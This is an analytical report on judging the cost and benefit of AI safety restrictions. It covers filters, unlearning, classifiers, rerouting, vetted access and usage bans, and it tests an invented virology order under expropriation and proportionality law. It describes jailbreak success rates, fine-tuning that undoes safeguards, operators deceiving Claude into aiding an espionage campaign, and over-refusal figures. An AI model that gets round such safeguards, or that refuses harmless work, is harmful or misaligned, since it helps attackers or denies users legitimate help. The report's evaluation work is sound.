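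Lawyers outside the commission criticised the reversal. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* warns that such reversals make settled cases less reliable as guides, and counts more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. A company that has spent money to comply with a settlement may also wonder why its rivals no longer have to.

The FTC dropped a limit on what a tool may offer, but it still prohibits fake reviews under a 2024 rule and has written to companies about that rule. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a move from policing the technology to policing the conduct. Banning the conduct burdens honest customers less than limiting the tool, but it works only if officials can find the people who post the reviews.

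### Regulatory impact assessment

Before a rule exists, officials often weigh its benefits and burdens in a regulatory impact assessment. They first describe the baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. They then list the options, including doing nothing, and estimate the costs and benefits of each against the baseline.

In its 2021 assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission compared options that ranged from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for every AI system. It preferred compulsory requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that complying with the law would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The assessment had no comparable figure for the benefits, such as fewer violations of fundamental rights.

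This is close to proportionality, except that officials apply it in advance and add up the effects on everyone. They therefore count the many moderate losses that the sole effects doctrine excludes. But they can overlook one company's ruin if the total is favourable.

The baseline is unusually hard to describe for AI. It has to include what developers would have done voluntarily and which other models people could use instead. If anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking, limiting one developer's model prevents few attacks. Officials' estimate of the baseline may also be out of date by the time the rule takes effect.

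Rare catastrophes cause a deeper problem. The usual formula is:

expected yearly benefit = (probability without the rule − probability with the rule) × loss

Suppose a restriction costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance before the restriction was 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected benefit is $500 million a year and the restriction is worthwhile. If it was 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is only $50 million, which is less than the restriction costs. Twenty years without a disaster would give officials almost no evidence about which figure is right, because the probability of that outcome is about 98% in the first case and 99.8% in the second.

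Companies pay the costs of safety restrictions every year and have every reason to document them. An assessment that counts only what can be measured will therefore tend to favour the companies. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and justify almost any restriction by multiplying a large enough disaster by an invented probability.

Working backwards from the cost can limit both mistakes. In the example, the restriction is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of disaster by at least $200 million ÷ $1 trillion, or 1 in 5,000. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance for federal agencies, recommends this kind of threshold analysis when officials can't put a figure on important benefits. Experts can then argue about whether a reduction of 1 in 5,000 is plausible, and everyone can see what the decision depends on, although the analysis doesn't reveal the true probability.

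### Three questions for an auditor

Auditors usually examine a restriction after a developer has promised or adopted it. If a developer says a filter will stop its model from explaining how to make viruses more dangerous, an auditor could check whether the filter is installed, whether it reduces risk, and how much it hinders users.

An auditor can examine whether a safety filter is installed, whether it reduces risk, and how much it burdens users, but a good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the other two. To check installation, the auditor needs settings, logs and some test requests for every product through which customers reach the model. Risk is harder to assess because a filter can run exactly as designed while people reword their requests to get round it or get the same help from another model. The burden on users includes refusals to biology students and vaccine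 researchers, slower answers and higher prices.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) counts it among the state's significant new AI laws. Its main duties apply to developers that train the very largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

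SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations", but the company decides how much to use them. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duty to assess and reduce systemic (very large-scale) risks is binding. Signatories must regularly review whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Their safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The code's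 examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training models to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users, so it covers capability removal, usage bans and access limits.

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open whether to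 turn the steps into law later.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the safeguard installed? | The developer must follow its own published framework | The developer must review whether it has followed its framework | An internal team and an external auditor check |
| Does it reduce risk? | The developer must explain how it assesses this | The developer must test this, usually with outside evaluators | Only so far as the company's own controls aim at it |
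| What does it cost users? | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so if it designs a filter to catch only the most obvious requests, an auditor can truthfully report that the filter works. A developer that aims to withstand a month of attempts by professional hackers could receive a worse report even if its safeguard is much better.

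The timetable adds to this difficulty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but need not have minimum standards for their controls until 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. No date has been set for finishing an audit.

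Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but financial auditors adopted independence rules to prevent much the same problem.

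Outsiders know even less about what federal officials examine. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to publish the framework for those reviews. Without access to the framework, a developer can't tell whether reviewers will consider how a proposed restriction affects its customers.

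Leaving out the effect on users matters most when someone has to choose between safeguards. Suppose one filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, while another stops 98% and wrongly refuses 1%. An audit that reports only the share of dangerous requests stopped makes the stricter filter look better. A regulator or judge needs both figures for both filters to decide whether the milder one would have been enough. None of SB 53, the code and the accord requires anyone to produce them.

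## How developers measure the benefit and cost of their own restrictions

A developer can measure what a restriction does better than a court or a regulator can, because it can run the same model with and without the restriction. To judge the result, it needs to know how much misuse the restriction prevents, how much misuse moves to other models, how much useful capability the model loses, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how much extra computing the restriction uses.

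### What to measure

Developers can rarely observe prevented misuse directly. Instead they test the model's harmful capability, for example by asking it about dangerous viruses, or count how often testers get round its safeguards. They also have to allow for people who give up on one model and succeed with another:

misuse prevented = attempts × (success rate without the restriction − success rate with it) × (1 − share who succeed elsewhere)

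Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and a filter cuts their success rate from 20% to 2%. The filter stops 180 of them. If two-thirds of those 180 get the same help from a rival's model, the filter prevents 60 cases of misuse.

Developers measure lost capability as the fall in the model's score on legitimate tasks. The rate of wrongful refusals is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Developers usually give the computing cost as a percentage of the cost of running the model.

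A filter can refuse only a small share of harmless requests and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones will stop 990 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones. The developer can truthfully report that it refuses only 1% of harmless requests, even though 91% of the refusals are mistakes.

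### Safety scores and safety effects

A model may score better on a safety test because it is more capable, rather than because a restriction made it safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models a general capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the results of each safety test followed that score. Several popular tests, including ones for truthfulness and ethical judgement, followed it closely, so a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored worse because they knew more dangerous information.

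A developer can avoid this confusion by comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one that is otherwise the same. Some of the best evidence since 2024 comes from such comparisons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their data and safeguards. Anthropic now sells the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards, and has published a score for each.

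Even a controlled comparison depends on a good test. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that knew no biology could therefore look dangerous. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the answers side by side.

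### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested capability removal by filtering out training text on subjects that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They first flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which caught about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore those on ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

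The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is small by commercial standards. On the harder version of the biology test, the filtered models did about as well as someone guessing. On tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

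That is good evidence that filtering need not damage a model generally, but weaker evidence about its effect on the people most likely to be hindered, such as vaccine researchers, whose work uses many of the same words as the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than too little, and they accept that this may affect the models in ways standard tests don't detect. A developer that wants to know how much usefulness the model has lost would have to test it on the legitimate work closest to the forbidden subject.

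In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduce this loss by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long article on infectious disease contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove only that paragraph. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced the models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep.

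The effect also grew with the size of the model. With filtering, the largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same performance in medicine. This is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would be of little use to the leading developers. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Medicine is also a much broader subject than how to make one class of weapon, so a filter for weapons might have to make finer distinctions.

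Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the genetic model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without many viral proteins. The study trains protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering, then measures how much computing it takes to restore the ability that filtering removed. This measure is useful because a regulator can compare the cost of restoring a capability with the budget of a student, a criminal group or a state.

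By August 2025, several of the largest developers had also mentioned filtering their training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect.

### Unlearning and how long removal lasts

Unlearning is meant to remove a capability after training, which is far cheaper than training a new model. In circuit breaking, a leading method, the developer trains the model further on examples of harmless and dangerous text. This training aims to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text, while changing it so much on dangerous text that the model can no longer use the relevant knowledge.

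In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well before anyone tampered with the models. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering on the harder version. Both had only minor effects on the models' general ability. A developer that measured the models only at release would have had little reason to pay for filtering.

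The difference appeared when the researchers trained the finished models further. Earlier studies had found that further training could undo existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant biology, more than ten times as many as models with the best unlearning methods. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, so a company could disable it by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Training on those articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

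Durability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change them, and the developer cannot recall those copies to repair a broken safeguard. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch what customers do and repair safeguards when they break.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering makes removal permanent. They say 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to do the first hundred could probably do the rest. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the experts who made the biology test and its accompanying texts spent more than $200,000. How well that expense would deter someone with money is unknown.

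A filtered model can also use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search engine. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination resisted every attack. This weakness is less serious if the information is easy to find, because the user could have read it without the model, and more serious if the user needs the model to explain it.

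Filtering training data works better for keeping facts out of a model than for changing its behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude, but can't work out a rare laboratory technique from general reading. They also tried teaching models false biology instead of just leaving out the dangerous material. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because the fake documents still taught them how biologists write.

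Removing a dangerous capability from a model burdens trusted and untrusted users alike, since nobody can switch on a capability the model doesn't have. Developers could work around this by giving approved scientists a database that supplies the missing knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions another technique that can produce two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it.

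### What classifiers cost

An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it.

Anthropic researchers published the standard early figures in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They trained classifiers on examples that a model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

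In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced the computation the method requires. A simple check screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, much as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* selects documents for a more capable classifier to review. This used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a single powerful classifier on every conversation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

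The number of wrongful refusals depends at least as much on how much a developer decides to block as on the quality of the classifier. The 0.05% applies to a system that blocked a narrow set of subjects, whereas Anthropic decided to block far more when it released Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Rerouting in Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and users received a notice when this happened. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one).

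Outside testers reported very different figures, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects.

| What the figure counts | Share rerouted or refused | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Tasks in a general test of useful work | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Questions about biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% | Vals AI |

All three can be right because the result depends on which requests are counted, as in the denominator problem in the law of expropriation. The restriction looks minor when the developer averages blocked requests over all its users, and nearly total when a biologist counts only their own. A developer that publishes only the average hides the group that bears most of the burden. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on investigating attacks.

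Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists lost a great deal compared with having an unrestricted Fable 5, but compared with having no Fable 5 at all, they lost nothing and everybody else gained a better model. The second comparison is fair only for as long as Anthropic needs to build the more precise classifier.

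In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut rerouting for biology by about 85%. Patients could now ask about their test results and students about cells, which removed a large burden from the public at what Anthropic considered little risk. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still of no use for professional drug research, and scientists had to wait for vetted access.

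An earlier fix, from June, shows why the calculation should include harm that moves elsewhere. The June export order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Close to 100% of would-be misusers could therefore have succeeded with another model, so blocking the technique prevented almost no misuse. The new classifier used to block it also wrongly stopped more harmless coding requests than the old one.

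If Anthropic's account is right, programmers were burdened by a safeguard whose main benefit was to persuade the government to lift its order. The company had an interest in playing down the report, and officials described the danger as much greater. But anyone with access to the other models can easily check the company's claim by repeating the test.

Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much skill they require and how easy they are to discover. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. Such ratings would also help officials decide when a restriction is worth its burden, provided someone other than the developer can check the scores.

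### The same model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Since both use the same underlying model, the 5.1-percentage-point difference is an estimate of how much the public safeguards reduce useful capability.

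The software writer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the 66 tasks concerned cybersecurity. The classifiers had reacted to work such as speeding up graphics chips and checking proofs, and an older model then did this work less well. The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain a good part of the gap, though Anthropic attributes it to the safeguards. Anthropic also says that an earlier, less precise set of cyber safeguards caused the interventions, so the loss may be smaller with the final set.

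Anthropic says the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that improvement comes from a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by building a better classifier or by permitting more. Both help users, but permitting more gives up some protection, and the 60% figure doesn't show how much each contributed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

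Rerouting requests to an older model can also create new risks. Quoting the system card, paddo reports that in one set of simulated attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack involved an answer from the older model. The classifiers had sent the most suspicious requests to the model that was easier to mislead. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. These are small effects in deliberately hostile tests, and the older model is less able to do serious damage, but a developer that tested only the new model would have missed them. This release was the first for which Anthropic ran its attack tests with all the public safeguards on.

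### Was Mythos Preview dangerous enough to hold back?

Before Fable 5, Anthropic limited access much more strictly. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

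Some people suspected a sales technique. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Access limits do create this problem, because they also keep out many of the people who could check whether they are necessary.

Some independent evidence did become available. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found the model more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

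Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models had nearly reached the top score on the older tests.

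The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and Epoch AI warns that this money may explain the increase as well as Mythos Preview does. Earlier models were already good at the task. In curl, heavily checked software for internet transfers, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

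Glasswing supplied both the model and the money, so it matters little to a judgment of the access limit which of them led to the discovery of the flaws. The months of delay were useful if defenders repaired flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. The benefit was also temporary, because if other developers only kept to the trend, their models would reach the level of Mythos Preview about seven months after April, in November 2026.

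Epoch AI concluded that the danger was not just hype, and that a wide release would probably have forced companies to fix flaws much faster to prevent a rise in successful attacks. The evidence supports restricting exploitation much more strongly than it supports restricting the search for flaws. Anthropic's public rules moved in the same direction with Fable 5.1, allowing the search for flaws while keeping the ban on exploits.

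### Do commercial motives matter if the danger is real?

Anthropic could gain commercially from holding a model back, because a model too dangerous for the public attracts attention and the selected customers paid well for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

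Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen its restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models. Customers have less reason to pay that price if the product keeps routing their requests to Opus. Anthropic widened access two months after the April announcement and narrowed the safeguards twice in the following three months, which fits both its stated plan and its interest in selling more.

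Someone who judges a restriction only by its effects doesn't count the managers' motives for or against it. If holding back a model prevents 60 attacks, that number is the same whether the managers were thinking of hospitals or revenue. Their motive is still a reason to doubt the company's own measurements, though a weaker one when outsiders such as Epoch AI reach similar results.

Motive can also make a restriction wider than the danger requires. The classifiers against distillation are the hardest to assess. Anthropic describes distillation as a safety risk because a rival could copy Claude's abilities and release them without safeguards, but stopping it also protects the company's lead. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5's classifiers also flagged requests about building cutting-edge AI, which any competitor might want help with. Epoch AI's evidence about hacking supports neither restriction.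 They need separate evidence that copied models have caused harm or are likely to, and that the harm would not happen anyway through models people can already download.

Vetted access reduces the burden on legitimate users without opening the model to everyone. By November 2026, when Anthropic released version 5.2, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company also uses Mythos to run a tool that scans business customers' software for flaws. Those customers get the results but cannot give the model other instructions, so the tool is a milder alternative to refusing them access.

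Developers say less about errors in vetting than about errors in classifiers. An approved organisation might misuse the model or lose control of an account. A small clinic or a foreign university might fail to qualify despite having a good reason to use it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. To measure the burden of vetting, a developer would need to publish how many applicants it turned down, how long the others waited, and how many refusals it later reversed.

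### Enforcing a usage ban

A usage ban has no effect on someone who ignores it unless the developer notices and acts. Anthropic, for example, could not see into the Pentagon systems that ran Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow its ban on using the model for mass surveillance. The developer of an open-weight model has the same problem with everyone who downloads it.

When a model runs on the developer's own service, the developer can look for violations and close accounts. Anthropic reports on its transparency page that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users made about 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed about 1,700 bans. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including influence campaigns and scams, since it began reporting on them in February 2024.

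These figures show that the companies enforce their rules, but not how well. A rise in banned accounts could mean better detection, more misuse, or one spammer opening accounts automatically. Similarly, Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that people appealed, which might mean that the bans were accurate or that appeals are hard to win.

Developers often detect misuse after some of the harm is done. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The operators had persuaded Claude that they were doing legitimate security tests and used it against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, investigated for ten days and closed the accounts as it found them. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect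 more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The ban helped limit both operations but did not prevent them.

Better detection usually requires the developer to keep more of its customers' data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to store all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from businesses whose data it had not kept before. It wanted to find attacks that are visible only across many requests, and promised not to train models on the data. For a law firm or a hospital, this loss of privacy could be worse than an occasional refusal. After complaints, Anthropic designed a system in which customers keep the data on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. That protects privacy better, but a company is less likely to report its own employees than an outsider is.

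To find out how well a ban works, a developer needs to estimate how many violators it fails to catch. It could ask testers to break the rules from accounts that its enforcement staff don't know about. If the staff catch 120 of 200 test accounts, the detection rate is 60%. If they caught 600 real violators in the same period, there were probably about 1,000 in total, and 400 escaped. This estimate assumes that real violators are as easy to catch as testers, but experienced criminals are probably harder, so the number who escaped could be considerably higher.

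## The same AI restriction judged under each test

Bonnitcha applied six legal approaches to *Piero Foresti*, a South African mining dispute, and the result depended on the approach. In that case, Italian companies claimed $380 million over a law that replaced their permanent mineral rights with temporary ones.

| Approach | Were rights in working mines expropriated? | Were unused rights expropriated? |
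|---|---|---|
| Loss of value (*Metalclad*) | Yes, if the mine made little money | Yes |
| Loss of ownership and control (*Pope & Talbot*) | No | Probably |
| Police powers (*Methanex*) | No | No |
| Several factors with no fixed weights (*Fireman's Fund*) | Very unlikely | Impossible to predict |
| *Penn Central* | No | Probably not |
| European Court of Human Rights | No | Probably not |

The state owes nothing for a highly profitable mine under any of the six approaches. The approaches give different answers for the unused rights, where the burden was heavy and the purpose was genuine.

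Bonnitcha used these results to argue against the arbitrator Jan Paulsson, who had said that no formula could decide such cases and that arbitrators had to judge each on its facts. The facts here were identical, but tribunals disagree about which facts are relevant before they look at any. Bonnitcha concluded that different approaches "necessarily" produce different outcomes. The profitable mines show that this is slightly too strong, and the outcomes in the table are predictions from simplified facts, not rulings.

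### An invented order to remove a capability

This case and its figures are invented. A developer sells an AI model to biologists. A regulator fears that someone will use it to make a dangerous virus, and orders the developer to remove the model's ability to help with virology. The product's yearly profit falls from €400 million to €60 million. The developer's total yearly profit was €4 billion before the order, so it loses 85% of the product's profit but 8.5% of its total profit.

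Experts put the yearly chance of a disaster costing €100 billion at 0.5% without a restriction and 0.1% with the virology features removed. The regulator could instead have limited the features to vetted laboratories, which would have reduced the chance to 0.14% and cost the developer €100 million a year.

| | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly burden | Benefit minus burden |
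|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 0.14% | €360m | €100m | €260m |
| Removal | 0.1% | €400m | €340m | €60m |

Removal passes a simple cost-benefit test, because its €400 million benefit exceeds its €340 million burden. But vetted access would provide €360 million of that benefit. Removing the capability instead adds €40 million of benefit and €240 million of burden, which an official who compares removal only with doing nothing will miss.

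If a disaster would cost €100 billion, vetted access leaves an expected loss of €140 million a year. Even a removal that eliminated all of this remaining risk would not be worth the extra burden of €240 million a year.

Removal becomes the better choice if the disaster would cost more than €600 billion. It reduces the yearly chance of disaster by 0.04 percentage points more than vetted access does, and €240 million ÷ 0.0004 is €600 billion. A loss that large is plausible, since estimates of Covid-19's cost to the world economy run to trillions.

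If a disaster would cost €1 trillion, removal is worth €160 million a year more than vetted access. But vetted access would again be the better option if it left a yearly risk of 0.12% instead of 0.14%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely.

The calculation also leaves out the scientists who use the model. If removal costs them more than €60 million a year in lost research, it fails even the simple test.

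### The order under each legal test

Suppose an investment treaty protects the developer, and the regulator acted in good faith after public hearings and applied the same rule to every company.

Under the sole effects doctrine, the developer might win if the arbitrators compare its loss with the value of the product, but would almost certainly lose if they compare it with the value of the whole company (the denominator problem). If they look at control instead of value, as in *Pope & Talbot*, the developer loses either way because it still owns, runs and sells the product. The size of the disaster doesn't affect any of these results.

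Under the police powers doctrine, the state owes no compensation. The regulator does not have to show that it considered vetted access, so the extra €240 million burden does not affect the result.

An American court applying *Penn Central* would probably also side with the regulator, because the order is a general rule that prevents harm. Even if the court looked at the product alone, the loss would be 85%, close to the level below which owners have rarely won.

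The developer would probably also lose at the European Court of Human Rights, even though that court uses proportionality. Bonnitcha explains that the court gives states much more freedom to control how people use property than to take it away. In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), a restaurant had to close after officials withdrew its alcohol licence over poor book-keeping. The court held that the existence of a milder option did not prove the withdrawal disproportionate. In an opinion discussed by the blog Strasbourg Observers (2018), Judge Lemmens similarly treated the failure to choose a milder measure as one consideration among several.

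A tribunal that strictly applied all four steps of proportionality might decide differently. The regulator's aim is legitimate and removal reduces the risk, so the result depends on how the tribunal treats vetted access. If the developer won and the arbitrators compensated it only for the avoidable loss, it would receive €240 million instead of €340 million for each year of the order.

### Does an alternative that is 90% as effective count?

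Vetted access provides 90% of the risk reduction that removal does. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, would not count it as a "less restrictive means", because he requires an alternative to achieve the aim just as well. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, objects that hardly any alternative would meet this requirement. German judges once struck down a ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate, because they held that a label would protect shoppers equally well. But some shoppers don't read labels, so the ban must have prevented more mistakes, and the judges had in practice accepted a slightly less effective alternative.

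Bilchitz would consider any alternative that achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner", and then ask whether the lighter burden justifies the loss of effectiveness. The phrase comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). To prevent identity theft, Alberta required a photograph of every licensed driver. The Hutterites, a Christian community, objected on religious grounds and proposed a licence without a photograph, marked as not valid for identification. Only a few hundred people were likely to want one, and the requirement already didn't cover the more than 700,000 Albertans who had no driving licence. The majority still rejected the proposal at this step because it would have increased the risk of fraud. In practice, the court was much stricter about alternatives than its wording suggests, and a developer proposing vetted access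 might lose for the same reason.

Judges can also make the comparison at the last step, the fair balance, as they did in the Supreme Court of Israel's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004). The case concerned about 40 kilometres of the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. This section would have cut Palestinian villagers off from much of their farmland. Israeli security experts proposed a less harmful route. The judges accepted the military commander's view that his route was safer, so the alternative was not equally effective. But they held that a measure is disproportionate if a slightly less effective one would do substantially less harm. According to *Judgment of the High Court of Justice in Beit Sourik*, a summary by the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, they ruled against 30 of the 40 kilometres.

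The virology order fails this relative test when the disaster would cost €100 billion, because the regulator could avoid about 71% of the burden by giving up 10% of the benefit.

If a court takes both steps seriously, it matters little at which one it considers vetted access. But judges are often reluctant to rely on the final balancing step. The Canadian court noted that Peter Hogg, a leading constitutional scholar, could not find a single case decided at that step. An experimental study, *Necessity or Balancing*, found that people made policy decisions that protected rights more when they looked for less restrictive means than when they weighed benefits against harms. The developer would therefore probably prefer that the court consider vetted access at the earlier step. The former German constitutional judge Dieter Grimm, whom Bilchitz discusses, warns that balancing at the earlier step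 disguises a value judgment as a technical one. Judges can reduce that danger by saying openly how much protection they are giving up, and for what. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (Dekhuijzen and De Hert, 2025) describes the debate about the test as far from settled.

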